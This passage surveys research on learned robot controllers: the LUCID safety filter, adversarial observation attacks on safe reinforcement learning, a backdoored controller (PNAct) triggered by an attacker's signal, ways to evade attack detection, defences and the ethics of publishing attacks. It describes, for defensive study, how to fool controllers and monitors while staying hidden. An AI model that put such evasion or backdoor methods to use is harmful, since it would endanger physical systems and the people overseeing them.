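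The first test of LUCID used a simulated car with a known worst case. The car moves at constant speed and must avoid a disc, while a disturbance shifts its position by a limited amount at each step. The controller saw only images. The test used 1,000 action sequences, half of which would lead to a failure under the worst disturbance. The car failed in 21.8 per cent of runs with a filter based on the world model's ordinary predictions, 3.4 per cent with a filter that took the worst of ten sampled predictions, and 2.1 per cent with LUCID.

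The method's accuracy depends heavily on its thresholds. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the requirement that predicted states resemble the training data, the method classified 76 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. Doubling the threshold on the shift made it misclassify 73 per cent of the safe states, and halving the threshold made it miss 27 per cent of the unsafe ones. With the calibrated thresholds, the two error rates were 2.3 and 6.6 per cent.

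A simulated robot arm had to slide one block onto another while the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. LUCID reduced failures from 54 to 19 per cent for one task policy and from 42 to 24 per cent for another. Success rates rose from 44 to 73 per cent and from 55 to 63 per cent. Without the check against the training data, the filter intervened so much that the robot never completed the task with either policy.

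The hardware tests used a Franka robot arm and the fried egg. Seo and Bajcsy trained the world model on 900 runs in which a person controlled the arm, and labelled the images in which the egg had fallen or flipped. To vary the friction, they left the spatula bare or covered it with one of two kinds of tape. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences on all three surfaces, using either LUCID or a filter based on ordinary predictions to correct the actions. They report that LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

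In a second experiment, the vision-language-action model π0.5 repeatedly proposed eight short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome. Ranking the sequences by their worst plausible outcome raised the number of successes from 7 to 14 out of 20 trials. Ranking them by the ordinary predictions did not improve on π0.5 alone. The samples are small and cover only one task, but the trials used a real robot and a disturbance that nobody had described to the controller.

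LUCID replaces a list of disturbances with a set of recorded runs, so its protection depends on what those runs contain. The adversary cannot produce an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent. If the egg never stuck to the spatula in the recordings, the controller is not trained to handle it. The hardware filter was calibrated on only 50 runs, and with that number conformal prediction can guarantee at most 98 per cent coverage. Seo and Bajcsy add that the guarantee may weaken as the adversary moves the predictions away from the recorded runs, and that penalties do not strictly prevent implausible predictions.

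A limit of 50 newtons is also easier to check than a limit on the shift in a learned distribution. A tester can pull the robot with a force gauge to see whether a real disturbance is within the limit. For LUCID, the tester must record new runs and see whether the world model's predictions stay within the thresholds. If they do not, the safety results from training do not cover the conditions in those runs.

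## Attacks on learned controllers and the defences tested against them

An attacker can train an adversary with the same reward a tester uses, and the adversary searches for ways to drive the system out of its safe set by the same process. The attacker and the tester differ in what they are allowed to do, what they know and what counts as success.

### Attackers and testers

A tester has the owner's permission to use the simulator and the controller's code, and can simulate as many crashes as the available computing power allows. An attacker has no permission and usually knows less. A threat model describes what the attacker knows and controls and which limits apply, and a reported success rate means little without one. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows how the controller works internally, and black-box otherwise.

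The attacker also has to stay unnoticed, at least until the system leaves its safe set, because an operator who suspects an attack can stop the machine. Published attacks therefore make only small changes to each signal, whereas a tester can openly apply any admissible disturbance.

A tester needs to find every weakness in a controller, but an attacker needs only one. If a controller has ten separate weaknesses and a search finds each with probability 0.9, the search has only a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten but is almost certain to find at least one. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. An attack that works one time in ten has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. If the first failure reveals the attacker, the chance stays at 10 per cent, so detecting attacks can protect a machine even when its controller is easy to fool.

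Most published attacks on safe reinforcement learning falsify what the controller observes, as in the example of the cart whose distance sensor read 30 cm too long.

### Attacks that raise the controller's reward

Early attacks on learned controllers tried to lower their reward, which often leaves a machine slow or lost but safe. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied controllers trained to maximise reward within a limit on safety violations, and showed that false readings that instead raise the reward can make these controllers unsafe.

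This follows from the definition of the best safe policy. Suppose that policy earns a reward of 100, and that breaking the limits would earn more. Any behaviour that earns 101 must exceed the cost budget, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. An attacker can therefore make an optimal controller unsafe by raising its reward above 100, without knowing where the limits are. This works only if the controller is already optimal and the false readings are large enough to raise its reward.

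The attacker in this threat model knows the controller's network and has critics that estimate its future reward and cost. One attack maximises the reward estimate and another the cost estimate. Liu and colleagues tested both on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that had to move along a corridor or around a circle. On the car's corridor task, the reward-maximising attack increased the average cost from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

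The attack doesn't always raise the reward, so a drop in reward can sometimes reveal it. The reward rose on four of the six tasks but fell by a third for the car on the circle and by more than four fifths for the drone on the circle. Real controllers are never exactly optimal, and an attack that relies on estimates of future reward can fail to raise the actual reward.

### Adversaries trained on reversed requirements

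Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked controllers trained on requirements in signal temporal logic. Each controller had to eventually reach a goal and always stay safe. The researchers reversed the safety requirement and trained an adversary to eventually make the system unsafe. They then fed the controller false readings to steer its actions towards the adversary's.

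The experiments varied what the attacker knew. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that broke the safety requirement under the largest tested change to the readings. Without an attack, fewer than 2 per cent of runs broke it.

| What the attacker knows | Point robot | Car on a circle | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and dynamics | 74.6 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Controller only | 62.4 | 32.6 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
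| Dynamics only | 52.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Neither | 38.6 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 |
| Neither, using the best of three older attacks | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 23.0 |

Knowing the controller and the dynamics made a large difference, especially for the car. On the point robot, attacks using the reversed requirement were clearly more effective than the older attacks. On the car and the motor, using it gained an attacker with neither kind of knowledge only 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 500 runs each.

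Even the attacker in the "neither" rows knows the safety requirement, can train in the same environment, and can read and alter every sensor. Getting this knowledge and access would be the hard part for someone outside a real plant.

Jiang and colleagues also attacked controllers trained with a cost budget by four different algorithms, on two tasks. They report that their attack beats the three older ones even without knowledge of the system. But they tested the two attacks of Liu and colleagues under the same restrictions, and at the largest change to the readings both did better than their own attack in all eight cases. On the car, the cost-raising attack caused violations in 47 to 54 per cent of runs, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for the reversed-requirement attack.

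Lowering the reward can also be the most effective attack. When a cart had to balance a pole, an adversary that reduced the reward caused a violation in every run at the two largest changes tested, while one that used the reversed safety requirement did so in about half. The task and the safety requirement here are both to keep the pole upright, so an adversary that makes the controller fail at the task also makes it violate the requirement.

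Jiang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the falsified readings make the machine seem closer to its goal than it is. A monitor that relies on those readings does not detect such an attack, but an independent sensor, such as a camera on the wall, could.

### An attack learned from twenty recordings

Many manufacturers keep their controllers' internals secret. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, asked whether recordings of ordinary, safe operation give an attacker enough information to attack such a controller. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes per controller and can practise in a matching environment. It never sees the controller's network or sends it trial inputs, and it has no labels for unsafe states. From the recordings and practice, it learns which states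 the controller tends to avoid. During the attack, it still has to read and alter the controller's observations at every step.

The researchers tested the attack on five simulated driving and flying tasks, with three limits per task on how much it could change the readings. It caused more violations than random errors of the same size in 12 of the 15 cases. In 7 of those 12, it also caused more than the attacks of Liu and colleagues, which had access to the controller's critics.

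At the largest limit, the average number of unsafe steps per run rose from 0.1 to 257 for a car on a corridor task and from 1.1 to 125 for a car on a circle. Runs last at most 300 steps, so at least 85 per cent of runs on the first task and 41 per cent on the second must have left the safe set. On a simulated road task, the average rose from 0.01 to 12 in runs of up to 1,001 steps, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 1 per cent. The reward on the road task stayed within 4 per cent of its normal value.

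Counting unsafe steps can make a stronger attack look weaker. On the drone's circle task, larger changes to the readings eventually lowered the number of unsafe steps, because the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. The share of steps that were unsafe still rose, from 9 to 26 per cent.

The attack worked about as well with recordings of a different controller on the same task as with recordings of the target. Across 33 comparisons, the median ratio of the cost caused using another controller's recordings to the cost caused using the target's own was 1.03. Keeping one product's logs private therefore gives little protection if similar machines' logs are public. Fan and colleagues did not test recordings from a different task or from a machine with different dynamics.

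They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The threat model was a compromised perception system, in which the attacker altered the numbers that a neural network had extracted from the camera image but did not try to fool the camera itself. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments, but in none of the 5 segments with random errors of the same size and none of the 20 without an attack.

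The average cost in the attacked segments was 65 per cent. This score counts the steps in which the robot was speeding or turning too fast, as well as every step it could not drive after leaving the track. Half the segments ended by about step 93 of 300, and a segment that ends at step 93 scores 69 per cent for the missing steps alone. The exits from the track are therefore the clearer result. The researchers did not alternate attacked and normal runs, although each session ended with normal ones.

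An attacker can also interfere before the controller is deployed. In *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the victim outsources the training or downloads a finished controller. The controller the victim receives stays within its limits until a signal chosen by the attacker appears, then breaks them while still collecting its reward. Tests without the signal cannot reveal the problem, however many are run.

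### Training a controller to ignore false readings

Two kinds of training aim to make a controller less sensitive to false readings. Adversarial training exposes the controller to an attack while it learns. State-adversarial regularisation penalises the controller whenever a small change to the readings would make it act very differently.

A bound proved by Liu and colleagues shows why the second approach might work. Falsifying one observation raises the expected discounted cost by at most

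2Lε (pC + γC/(1 − γ))

where ε is the largest change to the reading and C is the highest possible cost of one step. L measures how sharply the controller's choice of action changes with the reading, and p is the highest probability that any action leads straight to an unsafe state. With L = 0.1, ε = 0.05, p = 0, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99. Halving L halves it. At L = 0 the attack has no effect, but only because the controller ignores its sensors, so too strong a penalty can leave it unable to do its task.

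In their experiments, adversarial training worked much better. The table shows the average cost under the cost-raising attack, with the reward without an attack in brackets. Both defences used that attack during training, and each entry is averaged over five controllers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Regularisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, corridor | 184.0 (561) | 3.3 (552) | 0.0 (506) |
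| Drone, corridor | 79.0 (346) | 23.0 (223) | 3.0 (263) |
| Car, circle | 38.6 (447) | 91.1 (439) | 1.4 (270) |
| Drone, circle | 24.1 (707) | 54.7 (480) | 0.9 (310) |

On the circle tasks, regularisation gave worse results than ordinary training. Two of the three regularised controllers for a four-legged robot learned to do almost nothing on its circle task. Adversarial training kept the cost low throughout, but it reduced the reward on the circle tasks by between 10 and 56 per cent.

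Fan and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they attacked defended controllers that Liu and colleagues had released. This table gives the average cost under their recording-based attack.

| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
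| Regularised, original version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, cost-raising attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost by about a third for the car, but on the drone's corridor task it left the controller easier to attack than ordinary training did. Regularisation reduced the cost on every task, although it also lowered the reward the drone earned in the corridor without an attack. Fan and colleagues report a reward of 553, compared with 1,137 after ordinary training. They left out one other regularised controller because it earned almost no reward.

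Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Adversarial training prepares a controller for the attack used in training, but the attack from recordings chooses false readings differently. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested with the same limit on the size of the changes, 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, while the second table uses 0.10. If the released controllers were trained as the paper describes, that is two to four times their training limit. The second table also has only one controller per entry, and training with a different random seed might change the ranking.

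The very low figures for regularisation need similar caution, because the car's cost of 0.8 shows only that this attacker failed. Controllers trained in the same way had an average cost of 91 against an attacker that could use their cost critics, even though it changed the readings by only half as much. Run lengths may differ between the studies, but that could not explain such a gap. A defence tested only against an attacker without inside knowledge may therefore fail against one that has it.

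A wider safety margin helped on a task where neither table applies. Some of the car controllers for the corridor drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward, but they had no violations at the two smaller limits on the readings. At the largest limit, their average cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

Fan and colleagues also tried to spoil the recordings by adding noise or episodes of random behaviour. On the car's circle task, the attack then had between 71 and 125 per cent of its original effect. On the drone's corridor task, some spoiled recordings made it up to 25 times as effective. The noise weakened the attack on the drone's circle task, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training new controllers, the usual reason for releasing them.

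Jiang and colleagues suggest three defences but tested none of them: training the controller against their own adversary, formally verifying the system, and concealing the gradients, which show how the controller's actions change with its readings.

### Detecting an attacker who is still learning

A controller that can be fooled may still be safe if the operator notices the attack in time. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) analyses how long an attacker can stay hidden. The attacker intercepts both the commands sent to a machine and the readings that come back. It first watches these to learn how the machine behaves, then takes over the machine and sends the controller invented readings.

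The machine is linear, so with one state variable its next state is a times the present state, plus the control input and random noise. The controller knows a exactly and can subtract the predicted state from each new reading. In normal operation, only noise remains. Under attack, the remainder also contains e × y, where e is the attacker's error in estimating a, and y is the previous invented reading. Small errors hide in the noise for a time, but the evidence accumulates. If ε is small, the expected time to detection is roughly

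ln(1/ε) / C, with C = e² × (average of y²) / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the probability of missing the attack is about ε ln(1/ε).

If the attacker's estimate has an error e of 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the controller cancels all predictable motion, then the average of y² is about 1 and C is 0.00125. For ε = 0.01, which gives a miss probability of about 5 per cent, detection takes around 3,700 steps. If the controller adds random inputs with a variance of 9, the average of y² rises to about 10 and detection takes around 370 steps. An attacker with a perfect estimate has e = 0 and is never detected.

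Since e² is typically inversely proportional to the time spent watching, an attacker has to watch about twice as long to stay hidden twice as long. For a given error, detecting the attack in half the time takes about twice the control energy. The controller has to use this energy continuously, because an attack could begin at any time. The extra inputs also help an attacker who is still watching to estimate a, which offsets part of the gain. In simulations by Rangi and colleagues, controllers with more energetic inputs still detected more of the attackers who had watched for the same length of time.

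Detecting an attack prevents an exit from the safe set only if the detection happens before the exit. A cart standing 4 m from a wall reaches it in 20 steps at full acceleration, so a test that needs 370 steps would detect the attack after the collision. A designer therefore has to compare the detection time with the shortest exit time from the machine's normal working states. The analysis covers only linear systems in which all readings pass through the attacker. If even one reading reached the operator by another route, the deception would be much harder.

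### Minimax control against hidden attacks

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, extend the trade-off between damage and detection to nonlinear systems. Their attacker adds a bias θ to the natural disturbance and maximises

E[total cost] − λD

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily a statistical test can tell the biased disturbance from the natural one. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. For this kind of disturbance, D is half the expected sum of θ² over time. For any test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a missed attack is at least 1 − √(D/2).

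Suppose the natural disturbance adds up to a random total whose variance grows by 1 per second, and the attacker adds 0.2 per second. After one second, D is 0.02 and the two error probabilities sum to at least 0.9. Guessing gives a sum of 1, so the operator can do little better than guess. After 100 seconds, the attacker has added 20 to a total with a standard deviation of 10, D is 2, and the operator has a good chance of noticing. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that D may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods, which matter when the system leaves the safe set quickly.

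The defence is a zero-sum game in which the controller tries to lower E[total cost] − λD and the attacker tries to raise it. D measures how far the disturbance deviates from natural noise, and λ sets the penalty for that deviation. The disturbance has no fixed limit, but any deviation reduces the attacker's payoff. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a car's cruise control, the attacker could covertly drive the system into unsafe regions, and the controller could adapt its policy to counter the attack.

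The protection depends on λ, which the game assumes both players know. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered after the crash has a lower λ and will attack more aggressively than the controller expects. The game is also based on average cost, so it protects the safe set only if the designer assigns a high enough cost to unsafe states.

### Choosing a safe region before the attack

Another defence is to choose where the machine may operate. Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*, assume that the attacker knows the defender's design. They model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first picks a region of states to stay in, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding how to use a limited amount of interference. The defender therefore looks for the region with the best worst-case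 outcome.

The score measures how far inside the region the controller can always bring the next state. A score of 0.2 means at least 0.2 from every edge. If the score is negative, an attack can push some state out of the region. If it is zero or higher, the region lies within the robust safe set for that attack budget.

An attacker can divide the budget in infinitely many ways, but for linear systems and regions with flat sides, the worst attack is always at a corner of the set of possible budgets. Athanasopoulos and colleagues can therefore solve the game exactly with a finite number of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The defender has to check one region against all the corners. Picking the best region for each attack separately would be too optimistic, because the defender cannot change the region once the attacker has moved.

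The example is a simplified power grid with two state variables, the deviations of frequency and mechanical power from normal. The controller adjusts a generator and a battery, and the attacker can disturb either variable. Whether the controller sees the disturbance and the attack before it acts affects the margin more than the shape of the region does. If it sees them, the best rectangular region has a margin of 0.479 and the best six-sided one has 0.644. If it sees only the state, the best margin is 0.160, which a rectangle achieves.

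Unlike the test results for trained defences, the guarantee holds for every attack within the budget. But the method needs a linear model, and the example has no learned controller. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who replaces the readings altogether.

### Real incidents

Patil and colleagues name two real attacks among the reasons for their work. In 2000, a man sent radio commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. He had worked for the company that installed the stations' control system. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and replayed recorded readings so that the operators saw normal operation.

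The Maroochy and Stuxnet attacks both pushed a physical process past its limits, but neither used a learned policy. A person chose the commands at Maroochy, and Stuxnet followed sequences its programmers had written in advance. Stuxnet also used the kind of deception that Rangi and colleagues analyse, but with recorded readings instead of invented ones.

The studies of learned attacks described here used simulations and one laboratory robot, and none reports a real incident in which an attacker used a trained policy. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because plant owners often keep incidents private and investigators may not be able to tell from a log of false readings whether a neural network or an ordinary program produced them.

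### Whether to publish attacks

Researchers who publish attacks mainly argue that defenders need to know about them. Liu and colleagues say that a controller that fails under attack is not truly safe in the physical world, and they released their code so that others could study the problem. Guo and colleagues also published their code and describe their work as a warning about the risks of safe reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues argue that systems need stronger security before people use them in safety-critical settings.

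Liu and colleagues released their defended controllers, which allowed Fan and colleagues to attack them and find that adversarial training gave much less protection than the original results suggested. Without the release, a manufacturer might have relied on that defence.

The argument for withholding this research is that attackers can use it as soon as it is published, while defenders may need years to retrain and replace controllers already in service. The defences also reduce reward, so some owners may never adopt them. Jiang and colleagues recommend hiding information that shows how a controller responds to its readings. Their results suggest that secrecy can help, since the car's violation rate fell from 90 to 19 per cent when the attacker knew neither the controller nor the dynamics.

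Secrecy gave less protection in Fan and colleagues' robot experiment. Hiding the controller's network lowered the average harm from their attack from 82 to 65 per cent, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Their results also raise the question of secrecy for recordings of normal operation, which companies and laboratories share to help others train safe controllers. Fan and colleagues propose studying how the size and diversity of such datasets affect attacks, so that owners can better decide what to release.

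The case for withholding an attack is strongest when it was trained against a particular machine in service, because publishing it would give an attacker something ready to use and teach other researchers little. The case is weaker for a general method tested on public simulators, because defenders need it to check their own controllers and an attacker would still have to gain access to the machine's sensors or commands.
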